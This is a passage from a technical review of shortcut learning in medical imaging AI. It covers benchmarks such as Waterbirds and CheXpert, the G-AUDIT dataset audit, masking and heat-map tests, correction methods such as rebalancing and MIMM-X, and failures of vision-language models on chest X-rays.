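*K* = log(*P*<sub>reweighted</sub> / *P*<sub>ordinary</sub>).

Each term is the probability that a network gives to the correct labels in the worst group. The first term comes from a network trained with more weight on small groups, and the second from a network trained in the ordinary way. In altered versions of Waterbirds, *K* rose when the correlation was stronger or the birds had added noise, and fell when the backgrounds had added noise. The results suggest that a network relies more on a shortcut when the real signs are hard to see. This would be difficult to test as cleanly in patients.

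A fixed public dataset also makes it easy to compare many methods. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical.

There is some evidence that results on bird images carry over to X-rays. Bell and colleagues found nearly the same *K* for Waterbirds (1.32) and CheXpert (1.35). They then chose a method for CheXpert by its performance on the benchmark with the closest *K*, Citybirds, which is their version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. That method had a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% on CheXpert, compared with 75.1% for the best method and 71.8% for the method with the highest average across all the benchmarks. These differences are small, and the test covered only groups that CheXpert's records identify.

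### The case against

Which method performs best often depends on the benchmark. In the published results that Bell and colleagues analysed, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a benchmark with 60 image classes. They propose checking whether a benchmark gives similar results to others of similar difficulty, and Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert did comparatively well on this check. However, the check requires group labels, so it can't be used on a clinical dataset without them.

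Benchmarks can also differ from clinical data in the strength of the spurious correlation. When Müller and Berens varied this strength in images of handwritten digits, correcting for the shortcut brought no substantial gain until the correlation was stronger than 85%. A method's success at 95% may therefore be poor evidence that it would help in a hospital where the correlation is much weaker.

Clinical data also have problems other than spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues found that existing methods help with only some kinds of difference between training and test data. They class CheXpert as having too few cases of some diagnoses and some kinds of patient, but not as having a spurious correlation. They considered only certain attributes, so CheXpert could still have a spurious correlation involving a feature that nobody has labelled. They also found that raising worst-group accuracy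 can lower the worst precision (the lowest positive predictive value of any class), which could mean more false alarms in a hospital.

Waterbirds also makes it unusually easy to choose a good model. Sagawa and colleagues point out that their validation set is more balanced than a developer would get by splitting the available data. They expect tuning for the worst group to be harder and less reliable with a skewed validation set.

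Despite these objections, constructed benchmarks are useful for ruling out methods and studying why networks use shortcuts, though less so for choosing a method for a hospital. If a method can't stop a network from relying on the lake in a Waterbirds image, even with a label for every image, it probably won't work for a scanner setting that nobody can see. Success on Waterbirds is much weaker evidence that a method will work on clinical data, because the method may depend on exact group labels or on the spurious feature being safe to ignore.

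Resampled medical data provide a more realistic test, particularly when researchers try several correlation strengths and use features that cannot be separated from the anatomy. But someone must still name the spurious feature first. Even *SpurCon*, which reduces the labelling to a few images per category, needs an expert to define the categories.

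## Finding and reducing reliance on features nobody labelled

Hospital datasets rarely include a label for the feature that misleads a model. A developer can search the data for that feature before training, or look for signs of it in a trained model's behaviour. Reducing the model's reliance on it is a separate problem, because most correction methods work only on features that someone has already named.

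### Auditing a dataset before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presented G-AUDIT, a procedure that ranks the attributes recorded in a dataset by how likely they are to become shortcuts. G-AUDIT measures each attribute's utility, which is how much it reveals about the diagnosis, and its detectability, which is how well a network can read it from the image. An attribute needs both to become a shortcut. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

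For a set of images, the procedure works as follows:

1. Calculate the utility of each attribute *A* for the label *Y*, which is *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*). Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. A correction for chance keeps attributes with many categories from looking informative by luck.
2. Divide the images by diagnosis and train a separate network on each part to predict the attribute.
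3. Rotate the training and test images, so that every image gets a prediction from a network that has not seen it.
4. Calculate detectability, which is how much these predictions reveal about the attribute's true value.
5. Have experts review the attributes that score high on both measures.

Suppose that half of the images in a dataset show cancer and that two cameras took equal numbers of them. If 80% of one camera's images and 20% of the other's show cancer, knowing the camera lowers the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.72, so the camera's utility is 0.28. A network could predict the camera by recognising cancer, so the procedure divides the images by diagnosis to make the network recognise the camera itself, for example among malignant lesions alone.

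Drenkow and colleagues audited the 25,331 training images of ISIC's 2019 competition, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the size of the image ranked above every fact about the patient. Both can reveal which clinic or camera a picture came from, though neither has anything to do with cancer. The networks could still detect the original image sizes even though the researchers had resized all the images to 224 × 224 pixels before the audit. Skin colour had no utility, so it could not serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis here. A model could still do worse on dark skin for another reason, such as too few examples in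 its training data.

A utility of 0.05 is modest. In the two-camera example, it would mean that about 63% of one camera's images and 37% of the other's showed cancer. To estimate the effect of a shortcut this strong, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark's link to cancer was reversed. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is roughly an upper limit because the mark was perfectly visible and a complete reversal is unlikely in a real clinic.

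They also audited a dataset for predicting death in intensive care, with 34,386 records and 40 variables. Variables that were easy to detect included a missing temperature reading, the use of a ventilator, and drugs that raise blood pressure. The missing reading was easy to detect because the table stored it as a negative number. Some of these variables could lower the AUC by as much as 0.2. However, the use of a ventilator is also good evidence that a patient is gravely ill, and G-AUDIT cannot determine whether a model should use that evidence. The researchers leave this decision to people who know the field.

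A third audit, of software that detects stigmatising language in doctors' notes, shows that a flagged attribute can be a proxy for another. In two of three tasks, the medical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetric patients were women, so a model that used only the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

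G-AUDIT's main limit is that it examines only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drain problem automatically, but it could have done so only if the dataset recorded who had a drain. The NIH images had no such labels until other researchers added them. ICT&Health describes a skin clinic that regularly put rulers in its photographs. The 2025 audit did not include rulers as an attribute, so it could have pointed to them only indirectly, through an attribute such as year or image size.

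### Hiding the anatomy

A researcher using masking only has to know where in the image the disease should be visible, and does not need a list of attributes. If a model still predicts the disease when that area is hidden, it must be using something else.

In their preprint, Sourget and colleagues, whose PadChest models could detect pneumonia from images that did not show the lungs, also tested models trained on complete X-rays. For pleural effusion, such a model had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were blacked out along their outline, 0.47 when only the lungs were visible, and 0.91 when a rectangle around the lungs was visible. Effusion is a poor test case because the fluid collects around the lungs and may lie outside the outline. The pneumonia results are harder to explain medically, since the AUC stayed above chance as the researchers enlarged the black area, until the black area covered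 the whole image.

A radiology resident with five years' experience also read some of the masked X-rays. The resident recognised only 2 of the 35 findings in images with the lungs hidden, and one of these was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were therefore using information that a radiologist would not normally use.

If that information is specific to PadChest, it should be of little use elsewhere. On the NIH's X-rays, the networks trained with a black rectangle over the lungs had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, close to chance. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because these networks were trained only on partly covered X-rays and the NIH images were complete. Networks trained on complete X-rays also did much worse on the NIH images, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.72.

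The test can also miss a shortcut. On photographs of the retina, hiding the optic disc reduced the networks' performance to roughly chance, which suggested that they diagnosed glaucoma from the disc, as a doctor would. But doctors look at the ratio between the disc and the cup, a hollow at its centre, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues took a network trained on images that showed only the disc. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones, the AUC rose to 1.0.

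The network had evidently learned to associate a larger optic disc with glaucoma. Masking could not reveal this because covering the disc hid both the shortcut and the real sign. Disc size varies between populations, so a model that relied on it could do worse on groups that were rare in its training data. A network trained on complete photographs might rely on size less, because they have no mask whose edge shows how large the disc is.

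### What heat maps can show

A heat map can suggest which parts of an image a network uses, and making one doesn't require retraining the network. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides different parts of an image, records how the network's score changes, and divides the credit for the score among the parts. The map highlighted a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart in one X-ray, and the heart itself in another X-ray without a pacemaker. The network could evidently use both, so a few maps that highlight the heart do not rule out a shortcut in other patients.

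Heat maps work best when the feature is a distinct object that a person recognises. When Sourget and colleagues hid the lungs, the maps highlighted patches at the edge of the image where nobody could see anything of interest. Those maps show that something is wrong but don't explain it in a way that a developer could act on.

A heat map also shows only the location that the network uses, not which property it uses there. In the glaucoma images, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, which is the right place, but the network may have been measuring only the disc's size. Traces that cover the whole image, such as scanner noise, have no particular location. Sourget and colleagues warn that methods that explain one image at a time may miss them.

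### Searching among a model's errors

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. GEORGE and Domino, two methods that *SHORTKIT-ML* describes, group images by a network's internal representations and look for groups where the network often fails. Olesen and colleagues found the chest drains and monitor cables this way. The search requires correct diagnoses but no record of the spurious feature.

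In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) object that this search relies on the network's own representation of the images. Training tends to make a network discard variation irrelevant to its task, so problematic images may not stand out in that representation. This is not always serious, since the features in the New York hip fracture study mainly reflected the scanner. But a network can be sensitive to something that its representation does not show clearly.

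Halimi and colleagues group the images by their frequency content instead. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with broad shapes at low frequencies and fine texture and noise at high ones. For each image, they average the strength of the waves at each frequency *r*, regardless of direction. This gives a profile *P*(*r*). The distance between two images is

*d* = 1 − corr(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>),

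where corr is the correlation between their profiles. Making an image twice as bright doubles its whole profile but leaves the correlation unchanged, so the method compares the balance of coarse and fine detail and ignores overall brightness. Two machines with different sharpness or noise should produce different profiles.

The researchers trained networks on CheXpert to detect atelectasis, consolidation and pleural effusion, then tested them on images from the CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, NIH and PadChest collections. They grouped test images with similar profiles into two to ten clusters. The networks' AUCs varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and share of diseased patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. Some of this variation may reflect the difference between CheXpert and the other three collections, because an image's profile probably helps to identify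 its collection.

Clustering the images from each external collection separately nearly always revealed a cluster with a much lower AUC. The networks also often did worse on images with very unusual profiles, though on PadChest they were better than average at detecting atelectasis and effusion in such images. These results are less certain because a cluster could have as few as ten images, and an AUC from so few varies widely by chance.

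Forming the clusters requires no metadata or diagnoses, so a hospital could use them to flag new images on which a model may be unreliable. However, the clusters do not identify the cause, and Halimi and colleagues could not readily explain the differences by anything visible in the images or by the patients' demographics. The low AUC may also have a cause other than a shortcut, since a blurred X-ray is harder to read.

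Automatic searches also produce false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines more than 20 methods that look for traces of a named attribute, such as sex, in a network's internal features. Its developers tested 12 of them on artificial features. When the features contained no trace of the attribute, three methods still reported one every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms. However, this rule would have missed a weak shortcut that only five methods flagged, presumably including the three that gave false alarms.

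On CheXpert, six to eight of 13 methods flagged sex, depending on the network. Excluding the three unreliable methods left three to five of ten. Even agreement among the reliable methods would mainly show that a network encodes sex, not that it uses sex to make predictions. Researchers can check whether a network uses a suggested feature by testing it on a matched test set or by editing the feature into images, as *RoentMod* does with diseases.

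### Three ways to correct a model

Once a developer has identified and labelled a spurious feature, several methods can reduce a model's reliance on it. Müller and Berens compared three kinds.

Rebalancing changes the training data. In one CheXpert experiment, 95% of the images were of men with pleural effusion or women without it. In 10,000 such images, there would be about 4,750 from each of these groups, but only 250 of women with effusion and 250 of men without it. Showing the network each image from the two small groups 19 times makes all four groups equally common, so sex no longer predicts effusion. But the network then sees the same few hundred patients repeatedly and may memorise them.

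Adversarial removal changes the training objective. A second classifier tries to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal features, while the network learns features that make this difficult. The network minimises

*L*<sub>diagnosis</sub> − *λL*<sub>sex</sub>,

where *L*<sub>sex</sub> is the second classifier's loss and *λ* sets how much weight it gets. The minus sign rewards the network when the second classifier fails.

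Feature disentanglement keeps the information about sex but stores it separately. The network's features are split into two parts, *z*<sub>1</sub> for the diagnosis and *z*<sub>2</sub> for sex, and each part feeds its own classifier. Training minimises

*L*<sub>diagnosis</sub> + *L*<sub>sex</sub> + *λD*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>),

leaving aside constant factors. The last term, *D*, penalises any statistical dependence between the two parts. Müller and Berens tried three versions of it: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy.

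They tested the methods on CheXpert and on the retinal scans with an artificial image filter. The table gives AUCs on test sets where the spurious correlation was absent or reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from the features meant for diagnosing effusion (chance is 50%).

| Method | Effusion, absent | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, absent | Drusen, reversed | Sex recognised |
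|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 82% |

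Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with disentanglement. On the retinal scans, the combination was clearly better and its results varied much less between training runs. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well. It left much more information about sex in the diagnostic features, but its AUC was only 0.01 lower when the correlation was reversed.

Distance correlation achieved little on the X-rays without rebalancing, probably because effusion and sex really are correlated in the skewed training data. Even perfect features for each would therefore depend on each other, and the penalty would discourage them. Rebalancing removes this problem, but the problem cannot be the whole explanation, because mutual information worked well without rebalancing. Maximum mean discrepancy has a more basic weakness as a penalty here. It measures whether two sets of numbers have the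 same distribution, so if *z*<sub>2</sub> were an exact copy of *z*<sub>1</sub>, the penalty would be zero despite complete dependence.

The experiment simplified the problem by making the networks reduce each image to four numbers, two for the diagnosis and two for the spurious feature, whereas an ordinary classifier keeps hundreds. Each dataset also had only one labelled spurious feature.

### Several spurious features at once

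Fay and colleagues designed MIMM-X to handle more than one. It sets aside a separate part of the network's features for each spurious feature and minimises the mutual information between all of these and the part used for diagnosis. They ran three experiments:

- Telling people under 51 from people over 57 in brain scans, where sex and the study that supplied the scan (one British, one German) each matched the age group in 90% of training cases.
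- Detecting pleural effusion in CheXpert, where sex and age each matched the diagnosis in 90% of training cases.
- Detecting pleural effusion where only sex had an artificial correlation with it. Age and other lung diseases kept their natural distributions.

The table gives accuracy when the test set had the same correlations as the training data, reversed correlations or none:

| Experiment and method | Same | Reversed | None |
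|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, no correction | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Brain scans, rebalancing | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Brain scans, MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| Effusion with sex and age, no correction | 82.6% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Effusion with sex and age, rebalancing | 77.7% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Effusion with sex and age, MIMM-X | 86.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Effusion with natural factors, no correction | 85.4% | 57.4% | 71.5% |
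| Effusion with natural factors, rebalancing | 74.2% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| Effusion with natural factors, MIMM-X | 81.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |

MIMM-X and rebalancing both greatly reduced the damage from reversed correlations. MIMM-X had the highest accuracy on the reversed test sets, as Fay and colleagues emphasise, but it led rebalancing by at most 0.9 percentage points. On brain scans without a correlation, rebalancing was almost five points better. The practical advantage of MIMM-X is that it does not enlarge the training set, whereas rebalancing more than tripled it in the brain experiment.

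The result for other lung diseases is weak evidence that MIMM-X can remove a comorbidity shortcut. The part of the network meant to recognise those diseases was only about 58% accurate, so it contained little information about them to separate from the diagnosis.

MIMM-X also depended heavily on how the researchers balanced its objectives. In the brain experiment, its accuracy on the reversed test set ranged from 33.2% to 82.8%, depending on which of two extra components they included. On data like the training data, the version that scored 33.2% was 94.2% accurate and the final version was 84.2% accurate, so a developer without a reversed test set would probably have chosen the wrong version.

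### From bird photographs to hospital images

Many correction methods first showed gains on Waterbirds, and researchers have since tested whether those gains extend to medical images. *Change is Hard*, a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues, gave no reason to expect them to extend to CheXpert, since it did not class that dataset's main problem as a spurious correlation.

Developers usually choose among models by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation images. Yang and colleagues found that choosing by worst-class accuracy, which requires only diagnosis labels, worked surprisingly well. For a single disease, worst-class accuracy is the lower of a model's accuracy on diseased patients and its accuracy on healthy patients. Because it averages over each class, it can hide poor performance on a subset, such as pneumothorax patients without a drain.

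On Waterbirds, methods that use no group labels now perform nearly as well as methods that do. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% for DISC, which uses no group labels, and 89.9% for group distributionally robust optimization, which needs them for every training image. DFR, which retrains only a network's final layer and needs group labels only for the validation images, reached 92.9%.

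Later tests on medical images are encouraging but limited. *SpurCon* reports higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on Waterbirds, ISIC 2020 and CheXpert. On ISIC 2020, an ordinary classifier had higher average accuracy than SpurCon but misclassified every image in at least one group, giving it a worst-group accuracy of zero. Cancer is rare in that dataset, which may have contributed to this failure as much as any shortcut did. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also tests its method on Waterbirds and ISIC, but it measures worst-group accuracy on the birds and AUC on the skin images, so the two results are not directly comparable.

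These tests use groups that researchers have defined. A method may not need group labels for training, but researchers still need them to measure whether it worked. None of these results shows how well the methods handle a spurious feature that nobody has identified.

Automatic labels are not a reliable substitute for human ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares how correction methods perform with true group labels and with labels from SpRAy, which groups images with similar heat maps. On some datasets, SpRAy's labels were too poor to use. On the others, one correction method's results changed by more than ten percentage points in some cases, although a few methods occasionally did better with SpRAy's labels.

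### The costs of correction

Correction can make a model less accurate where the association still holds. In Fay and colleagues' brain experiment, MIMM-X was 12 percentage points less accurate than the uncorrected network when the test data had the same correlations as the training data. That loss is acceptable if the correlation is an accident of how the researchers assembled the data, but not if the feature carries useful information, as age often does. Adversarial removal is particularly risky in that case because it is designed to remove the information altogether.

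To label the groups, someone also has to look at thousands of X-rays and record which patients have a drain, and a radiologist's time is expensive. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. One disease and five such features give 64 groups, and some may have no patients, leaving rebalancing no images to repeat for those groups.

A model corrected for one shortcut may also switch to another. Fay and colleagues tested an earlier version of their method, which can remove only one spurious feature at a time, on the brain scans that had two spurious features. Average accuracy on the reversed test set was 45.7%, worse than guessing, because the model could still use the other feature. The same could happen with a feature that nobody has labelled.

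### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can answer written questions about an image, and some also use the patient's history. Sourget and colleagues suggested that such context might make a model rely less on shortcuts in the pixels but could also introduce new ones. Studies published in 2026 suggest that it does introduce new shortcuts.

A model can use the question itself as a shortcut and answer without relying on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. It answered 55.3% correctly, a higher share than two of the systems that were given the images. On a set of questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A high score on such questions is therefore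 poor evidence that a model has used the X-ray.

The patient's history can mislead a model in a similar way. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested general and medical models on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR while changing the accompanying text. The models' decisions depended mainly on the text, even when the image contained the evidence. Irrelevant history affected the answers, as did rewording a question without changing its meaning. This is a problem for the proposal to give models clinical context as a separate input, because the model may give that context too much weight even if a doctor can check what was entered.

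A good average can also conceal complete failure on one disease. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five freely available models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about NIH X-rays. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and each of seven findings had 432 positive cases. One of the models answered "no" to nearly everything. The results for the other four were:

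| Model | Accuracy, all findings | Pneumothoraces detected | Dependence on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 38% | 0.418 |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67% | 0.457 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 0.075 |

Kale and Bajwa measured how much models depend on the image by replacing each X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite diagnosis and the same view. They counted how often the answer changed, then subtracted how often it changed after a trivial edit, such as a slight rotation. A model that used the image perfectly would score 1. HuatuoGPT and Qwen rarely changed their answers, but their explanations sounded expert, describing the signs of a collapsed lung and then stating that these were absent.

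The failure persisted on a second dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT and Qwen missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest. A version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of the 432 in the NIH images.

When Kale and Bajwa asked about drains in 150 of the pneumothorax X-rays, Qwen reported one in 52.7% of them but never diagnosed a pneumothorax. In one respect, this is the opposite of the chest drain shortcut, in which a model diagnoses pneumothorax because it detects a drain. A simple classifier trained on the internal features of the two failing models could still detect the disease, so those features contained some information that the models' answers did not reflect. As in hidden stratification, the average score conceals a failure, but here the failure affects a whole disease rather than a subset of one. It is also easier to find,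 because this requires only the diagnosis labels and a separate score for each disease.

Sourget and colleagues found that older vision-language models, which match images to phrases, tend to detect pneumothorax better when a drain is visible. Pedersen and colleagues report that one of these models, MedCLIP, is poorly calibrated.

### Keeping a record of known faults

Finding a spurious feature helps other researchers only if they hear about it. Many download a public dataset years after its release, and later discoveries about its flaws are scattered across papers that the download page may not mention. CheXpert was released without a datasheet, the standard document that describes how a dataset was made and what its limits are. Some of its creators later helped to write one, but *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original dataset does not link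 to it.

They propose a living review, which researchers would keep updating as they find new faults. It would have three parts:

- A main paper, updated at regular intervals.
- Separate documents on individual datasets, each with a permanent identifier so that others can cite it.
- A searchable database that links each dataset to later findings about it, such as shortcuts, extra labels and new versions.

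The proposal grew out of a year of online seminars and a workshop with about 50 researchers and clinicians. A demonstration version links 16 datasets of chest X-rays and skin lesions to 24 later findings. A developer who planned to train a pneumothorax model on NIH images could use such a database to learn about the chest drains in them and find the labels others had made for the drains. The developer could then use those labels in an audit like G-AUDIT, which cannot examine drains without them.

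The review would depend on volunteers, since its founders do not expect to cover all of medical imaging or to maintain it forever. They hope that making its documents citable will encourage people to contribute. They have not yet set up a way to check the quality of contributions, so mistaken reports of shortcuts could enter the database.
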